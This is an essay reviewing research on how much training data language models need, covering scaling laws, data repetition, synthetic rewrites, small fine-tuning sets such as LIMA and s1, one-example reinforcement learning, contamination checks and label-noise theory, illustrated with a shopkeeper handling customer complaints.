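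The answer depends on the starting point. Chinchilla's best split is about 20 tokens per weight, but developers who want a small model that is cheap to run now use as many as 2,000. Much of that data makes up for the model's small size. Starting from 2,000 tokens per weight, the corrected formula gives a roughly 160-fold saving, much more than Patel allowed, but most of the gap remains.

The formula also assumes that size and data affect the loss separately, that the training method stays the same, and that the pattern continues far beyond the models in the original experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it works badly for models with very few tokens per weight, of which an infinitely large model is the extreme case. The five such runs had unexpectedly high losses, so even a factor of 7 may be too high with standard methods. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which size and data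 interact, and in most cases it predicts the results of untried combinations better than Chinchilla's does.

It is also hard to say where people belong on this curve. Gwern points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people can, though people are far better at most tasks anyone wants done. Young adults, after 200 million words, don't reach as low a loss as a model trained on trillions, but they have learned abilities that the formula doesn't measure. The calculation is therefore good evidence that making today's models bigger won't close the gap, but weaker evidence for Patel's further conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve.

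### Getting more from the same text

Until recently, developers had little reason to use data sparingly, because new web text cost less than getting more out of existing text. That is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. They asked how good a model could get with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person.

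Training on the same text several times helped at first. After too many passes the models overfitted, fitting the training text more closely but getting worse at predicting new text. Making the model bigger eventually caused overfitting too. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, so a pattern persists only if the training data keeps reinforcing it. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that corrupting the text, for example by replacing random tokens, also delays overfitting.

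Another approach is to have a model write more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each document 32 times, but gained more by inserting passages into the original that explain how each part leads to the next. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) repeated their data the most. They trained five models on 100 million tokens for a combined 960 passes, saved a copy every two passes, taught most copies partly from the one before, and combined the copies' predictions.

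| Method | Real text | Factor by which it cut the data needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one large model | 200 million tokens | 2.09 | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
| Five such models averaged | 200 million tokens | 3.75 | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
| 32 rewrites of each document | 200 million tokens | 1.48 | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |
| 32 inserted explanations in each document | 200 million tokens | 1.80 | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |
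| Many passes, many saved copies | 100 million tokens | 12.9 | Mandal and colleagues |
| Eight averaged models, extra maths training only | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |

The two weight-decay results are measured savings. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models raises the saving to a factor of 5.17. The rows can't be multiplied together because each group started from a different baseline. Mandal and colleagues used a simple reference program as theirs. Averaging eight carefully trained ordinary models had already given a factor of about 10 over that program, and their new method raised the factor to 12.9, or to 16 on a set of three question-answering tests.

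The rewriting results also depend on data not counted in the small training set, because the model that did the rewriting, Llama 3.1, had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that a rewriting model trained on the same small set could also help, given enough computing power, but they haven't shown this with a model trained from scratch.

The maths result bears on Patel's claim about further skills because the experiment started with a pretrained model. With 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, the averaged models scored 40.6% across three tests, while a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The usual training evidently wasted a lot of data, so the amount laboratories use is a poor guide to how much models need. But 4 billion tokens is still 20 times all the language a person encounters by adulthood, and this was for one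 subject.

BabyLM, an annual competition, limits entrants' training text to an amount closer to what a child encounters. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set limits of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) adds that the standard tracks allow ten passes through the text but any amount of computing. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained to fill in hidden words, with the selection of hidden words changing during training. Training models on simple text before difficult text has made little difference. The competition ranks models by their scores on language tests, which can't be converted directly into an amount of data saved.

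### What lies under the examples

Nobody has tested whether Mandal and colleagues' 12.9-fold reduction in data would carry over to a model that now needs 15 trillion tokens. If it did, the model would still need more than a trillion, over 5,000 times what a person encounters by adulthood.

The gap between people and models matters for reliability because people can only check a limited amount of text. Reading at 250 words a minute, seven people working full time could get through 200 million words in about a year. Fifteen trillion tokens would take them more than 50,000 years. If a model could learn from as little text as a person does, people could read and correct everything that went into its prior, and the model would then generalise from a few good examples using a prior built from checked text.

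There are some early ideas for training models on less data. Knoche describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) began training a model on patterns produced by simple random rules on a grid, with no human text. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared the model for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did, though the improvement was modest and the model still needed ordinary text afterwards. Gwern proposes training enormous models on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, hoping that this would force them to generalise instead of memorising. The proposal is speculative and untested. Forethought expects AI systems that do AI research to discover a learning method at least as efficient as human learning.

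For now, few-shot learning is also subject to the argument's first premise, that behaviour learned from bulk data inherits the data's faults. The shopkeeper can read all five of her examples, but the model extends them to new complaints using a prior learned from trillions of tokens that nobody has read. If companies on the web usually dismiss customers who have been hurt, the model may have learned that pattern, and five good replies about parcels and kettles don't show that such customers should be treated differently.

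## Small fine-tuning sets: bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

The shopkeeper can also collect a few hundred good replies and fine-tune a model on them, instead of keeping her examples in a prompt. How well this works depends largely on whether the model could already do the task. If it could, the examples only have to bring the ability out, which researchers call elicitation. Teaching the model a new ability usually takes many more examples.

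### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Around 2023, developers often turned a pretrained model into a chatbot with a very large set of examples, sometimes millions, followed by reinforcement learning from people's ratings. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion weights, on exactly 1,000 examples and used no reinforcement learning. They selected 750 prompts and responses for quality and variety from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The set totalled about 750,000 tokens, which one person could read in roughly a working week.

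Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They rated its response as equal to or better than that of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. For instance, LIMA could hold a conversation although its fine-tuning set contained none, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this.

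*MetaAI*, a forum post, objects that the 43% includes ties, and that a tie meant only that the rater thought neither response was significantly better.

| Rival | Raters preferred LIMA | Tie | Raters preferred the rival | Estimated result without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64 to 36 |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54 to 46 |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45 to 55 |
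| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34 to 66 |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29 to 71 |

The estimates in the last column assume that raters' preferences follow a bell curve and that raters call a tie when the difference is small. If ties are discarded instead, LIMA does worse against GPT-4, winning 24% of the remaining comparisons to GPT-4's 76%.

The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show how many examples a model needs, because the two systems differed in much more than their fine-tuning sets. The comparison with Alpaca is more useful because Zhou and colleagues made both models from the same LLaMA model. Alpaca's fine-tuning set had 52,000 automatically generated examples and LIMA's had only 1,000, yet people preferred LIMA's answers by a wide margin. This is good evidence that a small, careful set can please people more than a large, careless one, though it doesn't show that adding more careful examples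 wouldn't have helped.

The more serious objection in *MetaAI* is about reliability. A chatbot that gave slightly better answers than its rival but abused one user in ten could win this kind of test and still be the worse chatbot. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts, after including 13 examples of how to handle such requests in its training data. It responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. They didn't give these prompts to the other chatbots, so it is hard to say whether 80% was poor for 2023. But a shopkeeper couldn't accept a model that mishandled one sensitive complaint in five, however well its rivals performed.

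### How much a model still needs to be told

The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge", "abilities" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a measurement. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it can use the model's weights:

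C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights and P is a program.

Their running example is grade-school mathematics, with questions such as how many fruits three apples and two oranges make. Without a model, a program that answered 90% of such questions would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. A program that can use a language model needs only what the model lacks. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model has about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many complex tasks, only a short program is needed once a pretrained model is available.

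No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones, each of which sets an upper limit on the shortest length. Some of their programs put a few examples in the prompt. Others fine-tuned the model on a set of examples or added a few extra weights. They measured each program's length in bits and compressed any text in it with the model itself, so text the model could easily predict took up very few bits.

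On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without a program. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of Olmo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long (about 151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. Even the largest programs did not do much better.

They also measured what each stage of training contributes. With random weights, the smaller Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% on these questions. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 625 kilobytes. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the weights themselves, to reach its best score after pretraining. Post-training (all training after pretraining) raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. It also made the high scores that pretraining had made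 possible much easier to reach, and lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Post-training may have had part of this effect because it included the GSM8K training questions for both models.

Earlier critics had argued that fine-tuning can't be superficial, since scores on many tasks keep rising as the fine-tuning set grows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that it depends on the target score, because a model may need very little information to reach 72% and a great deal to reach a much higher score. This is reasonable, but it makes the superficiality of fine-tuning a matter of degree, and they decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial. Reliable behaviour requires scores near the top of the scale, where their own programs stopped helping.

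A short program can also take many examples to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the data or trial and error that went into finding it. A few kilobytes of extra weights may come from training on a whole dataset. There may well be a 500-byte program that makes a model handle complaints exactly as the shopkeeper would, even if her five examples aren't enough to find it.

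### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two groups tried the same approach on competition mathematics. Their examples were long worked solutions in which a model tries a method, checks it and corrects itself. Both groups fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult questions for high-school students. The LIMO model was trained on about 800 examples, and the s1 model (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) on 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that s1 scored 56.7%, compared with 26.7% for the original Qwen model. LIMO scored about the same.

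Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had a Google model write its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions from across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions.

A table in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* by Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) gives a score of 53.3% for training on the whole pool of 59,000 examples, which differs from s1's score by one correct answer on a 30-question test. But during the test, whenever s1 tried to stop reasoning, a program could add the word "Wait" to make it continue. Without this trick s1 scored 50.0%, so its score with the trick may not be directly comparable with the 53.3%. The extra 58,000 examples evidently did little good, but there is no sign that they did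 harm.

Muennighoff and colleagues used another model to check the thousand chosen examples, and it graded only 53.6% of the answers as correct. They had left the wrong ones in on purpose because they wanted to teach a process of reasoning. The success of s1 is therefore weak support for the claim that a few excellent examples produce reliable behaviour. It suggests that the model learned a way of working from the examples, including those with wrong answers.

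Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, found more evidence for this. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and varied the solutions' subject, number and length. The subject hardly mattered. A thousand solutions from any single branch of mathematics gave average scores between 51% and 59% on AIME 2024, and the models approached the test questions in much the same way. Length and number mattered more. With 500 or more long solutions, the models did well on questions of medium difficulty. Fine-tuning on only 100 lowered the overall score from 14.6% to 8.3%, so a very small set can make a model worse.

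The two groups disagree about how carefully the examples need choosing. Muennighoff and colleagues found that picking 1,000 at random, or choosing only for length or variety, lowered the score by about 30 points on average. Sun and colleagues found that choosing the solutions most similar to the test questions changed the overall score by less than a point compared with a varied random selection. The groups used solutions from different models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues' figures are steadier because they averaged at least eight attempts at each question. Tested that way, the original s1 scored 35.8%, and a later version that used R1's solutions scored 56.3%.

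The number of examples mattered most on harder questions. Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 questions into four difficulty levels, with only four questions in the easiest level.

| Training examples | Medium (10 questions) | Hard (12 questions) | Extremely hard (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% |
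| 5,000 | 91.3% | 47.9% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0% |
| 114,000 | 95.0% | 47.9% | 0% |
| 1 million | 97.5% | 64.6% | 0% |

The large gain on medium questions partly follows from how Sun and colleagues defined that level, as questions that models such as s1 usually get right. The last two rows are also less comparable with the rest because another group trained those models, though from the same starting point. Even so, the difference between medium and hard questions is large. A thousand examples were nearly enough for the medium questions, while the score on hard ones was still rising, unevenly, at a million. No amount of fine-tuning data helped on the extremely hard questions. Dohmatob and colleagues offer a theory to explain such results, in which a small set of difficult examples suits a model that is already strong at the task, while a weak model needs more data.

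Hard questions take more steps, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues split one geometry question into four parts. LIMO solved the first part every time, the second and third 87.5% of the time each, and the fourth 25% of the time. If the parts are independent, it should solve the whole question about 19% of the time (1 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.25). It solved it 12.5% of the time. QwQ-32B, a model with far more training, solved the fourth part 87.5% of the time and the whole question 75% of the time.

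The model fine-tuned on 1,000 varied examples solved 87% of the 30 questions at least once in 32 attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 90% at least once in eight. But the smaller model averaged only 56%, compared with 79% for R1. It could reach the right answer on nearly as many questions as R1, but much less reliably. This is the most important result here for anyone who wants reliable behaviour from a small set, because a customer sees only one attempt.

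### Reinforcement learning from one problem

With reinforcement learning, researchers have reduced the training set to a single example. This is possible because a program can score any number of the model's attempts at one problem against the known answer.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. The model answers the problem eight times, and each answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

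Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm changes the weights to make the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that group, so the problem has to be one that the model sometimes solves. Wang and colleagues filled each round of training with 128 copies of the problem, which made 1,024 attempts per round. They ran up to 2,000 rounds, so one example could produce about two million attempts.

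In the main example, the model has to calculate how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key gave 12.8. Even before training, the model usually got the earlier steps right, and it answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts.

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its score rose from 36.0% to 73.6% after training on the best single problem, a geometry question. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Wang and colleagues tried 14 problems one at a time, and 12 raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The model rarely or never earned a reward on the other two; one was too difficult,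 and the other had a wrong answer in the key.

Within 100 rounds the model was getting the sail problem right nearly every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than 1,000 rounds after that. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this happens because their method also rewards variety, so the model keeps trying new approaches and is penalised for those that don't reach the one known answer. Eventually its working on the sail problem mixed several languages together, but its solutions to new problems remained clear.

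Only part of the improvement was in mathematics. The study compared several treatments that give the model less information than a correct answer would, or give it a wrong answer.

| What the model received | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% |
| The sail problem and its own solution, in the prompt | 59.0% |
| Training with 4 as the "right" answer to the sail problem | 57.0% |
| Training that encouraged variety, with no rewards for answers | 63.4% |
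| Rewards for any answer in the required format | 65.4% |
| Rewards for the keyed answer to the sail problem | 72.8% |

Rewarding the format alone produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained by training on the sail problem. Before training, the model had put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its responses, and about 40% of them ended in repeated text. But the gain wasn't only in presentation, because the score still rose from 35.8% to about 74% when another model checked for a correct answer anywhere in the response, boxed or not. The untrained model often hadn't reached a correct answer at all, perhaps because it strayed from the problem before finishing.

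The last seven points did depend on the problem. When Wang and colleagues reduced it to "calculate the cube root of 2,048", training on it gave a score of 65.4%, no better than rewarding the format. The full problem evidently helped more because it has several steps to work through. But the model also improved at number theory and probability, neither of which appears in a question about wind and sails. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model already had the ability. This is a natural reading, and a test with prompting supports it. Putting the sail problem in the prompt of a larger Qwen model, without changing its weights, raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4%, almost as much as training did.

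Wang and colleagues say that learning from one example may take more computing than learning from many. They found their best problems by first training on all 1,209 and seeing where the model's success varied most.

### Where one example fails

Most of these surprising results came from Qwen models and mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, checked whether they held elsewhere. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, on mathematics and several kinds of logic task. To measure how strong a model already was at a task, they used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model gets c out of n attempts right, the estimate for one question is

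pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. A model that gets 2 out of 16 right has a pass@1 of 12.5% but a pass@8 of 77%. A low score on the first attempt can therefore hide a good deal of ability.

| Model and test | Already strong? | Before training | One chosen problem | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | Yes | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
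| Qwen, Operation | Yes | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama, Operation | Yes | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama, MATH500 | No | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | No | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | No | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

Operation is one part of a reasoning test, and SynLogic is a collection of 35 types of computer-generated puzzle. When a model was already strong at a task, training on one example produced most, or at least some, of the improvement that came from training on the full set. When the model was weak, one example had no effect or made it slightly worse, but training on the full set still worked. Full training took Qwen from solving almost none of the SynLogic puzzles to solving more than two-fifths, which looks like learning a new ability.

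However, the SynLogic comparison somewhat understates what a single example can do. Qwen had never solved the chosen puzzle in its first attempts, so every group of answers scored zero and gave no training signal. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on each of two easier puzzles, one that Qwen had solved in five of 16 attempts and one that it had solved in one of 16. Each model soon mastered its puzzle and improved at other puzzles of the same type, but not at different types. One example can therefore improve a model at a narrow kind of task that it sometimes manages. A broad improvement, like the one from the sail problem, seems to require a broad ability that the model already has.

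Even false rewards can bring out such an ability. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models got better at mathematics when rewarded at random or for wrong answers, but that Llama models did not. Wu and colleagues found much the same. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH500 from 40.8% to 57.5%, more than half the gain from correct rewards, and rewarding wrong answers raised it to 57.0%. Llama's score fell from 32.5% to 26.8% with random rewards. Correct rewards gave both models their best results on every test. But if random rewards can produce half the improvement, a higher score after training on one example is poor evidence that the example taught the model anything.

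Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining, so that almost any training would help it recall the answers. They gave Qwen and Llama the first 60% of each question and asked them to complete it. Qwen completed 21% of the MATH500 questions word for word, and 34% of those from AMC 2023, a maths competition. Llama completed 4% of the MATH500 questions and none from AMC 2023. Qwen's scores on these tests may therefore overstate its ability.

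Leaked questions are probably not the whole explanation. Neither model could complete any of the Operation questions, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score on them from 27.2% to 53.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on how strong the model already is. But their check detects only whole or partial matches in wording, so it can't rule out that Qwen had been trained on similar questions phrased differently.

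### A test for elicitation

These experiments suggest a test that anyone with a model and a set of new cases can carry out.

1. **Measure the model's reach before training.** State the required format clearly, let the model attempt each case many times, say 64, and record how often it succeeds on each.
2. **Run a control that contains no right answers.** Reward the format alone, or give rewards at random. Any improvement from this can't have come from the content of the examples.
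3. **Train on the small set and look at the cases separately.** If the improvement is mostly on cases that the model sometimes solved before, the examples have brought out an ability. If it begins to solve cases that it had never solved, they may have taught it one.
4. **Repeat with several times as many examples.** If the score on the difficult cases keeps rising, the small set had left something to learn.

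The first step is useful only if lucky guesses are rare. A model guessing at random on a yes/no question has a more than 99% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would have only a 6% chance of including the right answer. But 64 failures in a row don't prove that the ability is absent, because a model that succeeds in 4% of attempts will sometimes fail all 64.

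This test gives different results for the two kinds of training. The improvement from the sail problem looks mostly like elicitation, since the control reproduced four-fifths of it. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which the original models, given enough attempts, solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions is harder to classify. The original Qwen model solved 33% of the AIME questions at least once in eight attempts, and the later version of s1 solved 78%. Eight attempts are too few to be sure, but the training solutions came from a stronger model and may have taught Qwen a way of checking its work that it seldom used on its own.

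For the shopkeeper, the first step may be enough. If a model already writes a considerate apology for a late parcel in most attempts, a few examples should make it do so more consistently. If she wants it to tell customers with a sparking kettle to send the batch number to a particular address, she has to supply the address, because the model won't produce it in any number of attempts. If the model sends complaints about injuries to a manager in 13 of 20 attempts, it already has the ability, and a small set that includes such complaints will probably bring it out more often. But the results on hard AIME questions suggest that she may need far more examples to make the model do this almost every time.

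## Data quality: when a small clean set beats a large dirty one

If the shopkeeper needs more examples than she can write herself, she will have to take them from her archive of 40,000 old emails. She could train a model on all the emails, or spend a few weeks picking out several hundred good ones. The better choice depends on what is wrong with the archive and on what makes an example good.

An example can be good because it is correct, meaning that the reply follows the shop's rules. It can also be useful because it is difficult or close to the point where the right answer changes. A complaint about a kettle that arrived in pieces is easy to handle, but one about a kettle that failed a week after its guarantee ran out is hard. Diversity and coverage are properties of a whole set. Fifty complaints about fifty products are diverse, but if every customer was polite and nobody was hurt, they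 cover only some of the cases the model will handle.

Including difficult examples can conflict with keeping a dataset clean, because staff probably make most of their mistakes on difficult cases. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, argue that people's judgments of good and bad data may be unreliable anyway, and that an example's value is its effect on the trained model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) similarly concludes that two equally accurate sources of labels can differ greatly in value, because a model may pick up some of a source's mistakes and not others.

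### A theory of which examples to keep

Dohmatob and colleagues worked out when discarding data helps, for a simple mathematical case. Each example is a list x of d numbers drawn from a bell curve, and a rule is another list of d numbers. Applying the rule means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The answer is yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. When d is 2, the examples are points on a plane, and a straight line through the center separates yes from no. The rule can then be drawn as an arrow at right angles to that line, pointing into the yes side.

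The theory has three of these directions. The true rule t gives the right answers, the source s gave the answers in the training data, and the judge j selects which examples to keep. In the shop, t would be the policy the shopkeeper wants, s the staff who wrote the old replies, and j the shopkeeper herself as she reads through them.

The quality of the source is ρ, the cosine of the angle θ between s and t. A perfect source has ρ = 1, and one that does no better than guessing has ρ = 0. The source and the true rule disagree only in the two opposite wedges between their boundaries. Each wedge takes up θ of the full circle, so the source is wrong on a fraction 2θ/2π of examples:

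error = θ/π = arccos(ρ)/π

If ρ is 0.9, the angle is 25.8 degrees, and the source gets 25.8/180 = 14.4% of the answers wrong. To get only 1% wrong, it would need a ρ of 0.9995. The same formula gives the judge's error from the angle between j and t.

An example is harder the closer it is to the judge's boundary. The "keep hard" rule keeps examples within some distance α of the boundary, and the "keep easy" rule keeps those further away. A linear model then learns from the kept examples. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that when data is plentiful, the judge is excellent and the share to keep is fixed, keeping the hard examples is best if the source is also excellent, and keeping the easy ones is best if the source is poor.

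A poor source makes most of its mistakes near the true boundary. With ρ at 0.9, half of its answers exactly at the boundary are wrong, compared with only about 2% of those one standard deviation away. These hard examples are the most useful for locating the boundary if their answers are right, but the most misleading if their answers are wrong.

This does not settle whether to discard any examples. Dohmatob and colleagues compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random sample of the same size, and varied the share they kept.

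| | Strong source | Poor source |
|---|---|---|
| **Little data** | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| **Abundant data** | Keep a small share, the hardest | Keep everything |

Discarding data helped only when there was plenty of it and the source was strong. In this theory, a small clean set therefore beats a large one when the large one is already clean, which is nearly the opposite of the shopkeeper's situation. However, the comparison didn't include keeping the easy examples. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) showed that when data is scarce but the source and judge are perfect, it is best to keep the easiest 54%. The benefit is small. If each example contains 100 times as many numbers as there are examples, Dohmatob's formulas give an error of about 47.1% with this subset and 47.5% with all the data.

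The benefit is much larger when data is abundant. Suppose each of the shopkeeper's 40,000 emails was represented by 40 numbers, her staff had made no mistakes, and she judged perfectly. She should then keep about 80 of the hardest emails, or about two for each of the 40 numbers. A model trained on those would get 0.023% of cases wrong, compared with 0.76% for a model trained on all the emails. Dohmatob also found that the best selection leaves out the few examples closest to the boundary, a small correction to the earlier theory.

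But the judge has to know the true rule already and check all 40,000 emails to find those 80. The shopkeeper might manage this, since she may recognise a good decision even if she can't write down the rule behind it. The improvement also comes partly from a weakness of training with squared error, which penalises overconfident correct answers on easy examples. Thousands of these examples therefore distort the model's decision boundary. An ideal learner could improve just as fast without discarding any data.

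### From a linear model to real ones

Dohmatob and colleagues used their theory to explain why about a thousand examples were enough for good average scores in mathematics but not for good scores on hard questions. In their account, the Qwen model is a strong source for most questions but a weak one for the hardest.

The explanation is neat, but it doesn't fit the experiments closely. In the theory, a source supplies the answers in the training data, and in these experiments other models wrote the solutions, not Qwen. Nearly half the answers in the s1 set were wrong. The learner in the theory also knows nothing before training, whereas Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining. Elicitation explains the same results without these difficulties.

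Their test on ImageNet photographs is better evidence. They trained an image classifier, had it label pictures and select easy or hard ones, then trained on the selection. When the classifier had first been trained on only 160,000 pictures, and so was a weak source, keeping easy examples worked better. When it had been trained on 1.2 million, keeping hard ones worked better, and the result was close to training on the true labels. The classifier was a vision transformer, so the switch from easy to hard isn't limited to linear models. But because the same classifier was both source and judge, the test can't show what happens when a good judge corrects a poor source, which is what the shopkeeper hopes to do.

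Other checks provide weaker evidence about real models. The theory's predictions were within 2% of simulated errors on average, but the simulations used data built to fit the theory's assumptions. *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics* (2025) uses different mathematics and finds that discarding data by a fixed rule can help for a while but can't change the rate at which a model improves as data grows. This is less hopeful than Dohmatob's result, but the two may be compatible because Dohmatob's best selection rule isn't fixed and becomes stricter as the dataset grows.

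The linear theory also measures only average error and assumes that one boundary applies to every case. A complaint about a serious burn is an easy example because it clearly has to go to a manager, so a rule that keeps only hard examples would discard it. A linear model would lose little, because the cases nearer the boundary are enough to determine the answer, but a language model might have had no other example of what to do when someone is hurt.

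### Mistakes that cancel out and mistakes that don't

The poor source in this theory is wrong in a consistent way, because its whole boundary is tilted. Random mistakes are much less harmful. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that they leave the ranking of possible rules unchanged. Suppose each yes/no label has a probability η of being flipped, whatever the example. A rule with a true error rate of e will then disagree with the labels at a rate of

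e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

If 20% of labels are flipped, a rule with a true error rate of 5% appears to be wrong 23% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 15% appears to be wrong 29% of the time. The better rule still looks better, but the difference shrinks from 10 points to 6. If η is the fraction of labels flipped, the number of examples needed to tell the rules apart grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². Flipping 20% of labels therefore requires about 2.8 times as many examples as clean labels would, and flipping 40% requires 25 times as many.

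*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with data collected from scientific papers, points out that no purely statistical check can tell a consistent mistake from the truth once the mistake is in the majority. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge, such as the laws of physics or a record of where a figure came from. If the shop's whole staff had mistaken the 30-day limit on returns for 14 days, their replies would fit the 14-day rule perfectly, and the correct rule would appear to be wrong about every return between day 15 and day 30. The shopkeeper could find the mistake by checking the replies against her printed returns policy.

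AI-written labels often contain consistent mistakes. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained a small text classifier on each dataset's own trusted labels, then on labels from Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose prompts included three examples of each task.

| Task | Trusted labels | Labels from 3B model | Labels from 7B model |
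|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Political positions in manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Hate speech or merely offensive language | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

AI labels were almost as good as trusted ones for film reviews and much worse for manifestos. The classifiers trained on them also stopped improving sooner as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's error into two parts:

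total error ≈ gap between truth and labeller + gap between labeller and classifier

More labels only bring the classifier closer to the labeller. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested a model trained on an AI's labels to pick out names in text. About 79% of the names the model missed were at places where the AI labeller had also made a mistake. The share was 55% when the model found a name but gave it the wrong type, so not all of the model's errors came from the labeller.

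A modest amount of human checking recovered most of the lost accuracy. Lu and Smith asked the 7B model to label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and used human labels wherever its answers changed. Accuracy rose from 92.7% to 95.1% on products and from 71.5% to 81.6% on manifestos. This method can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

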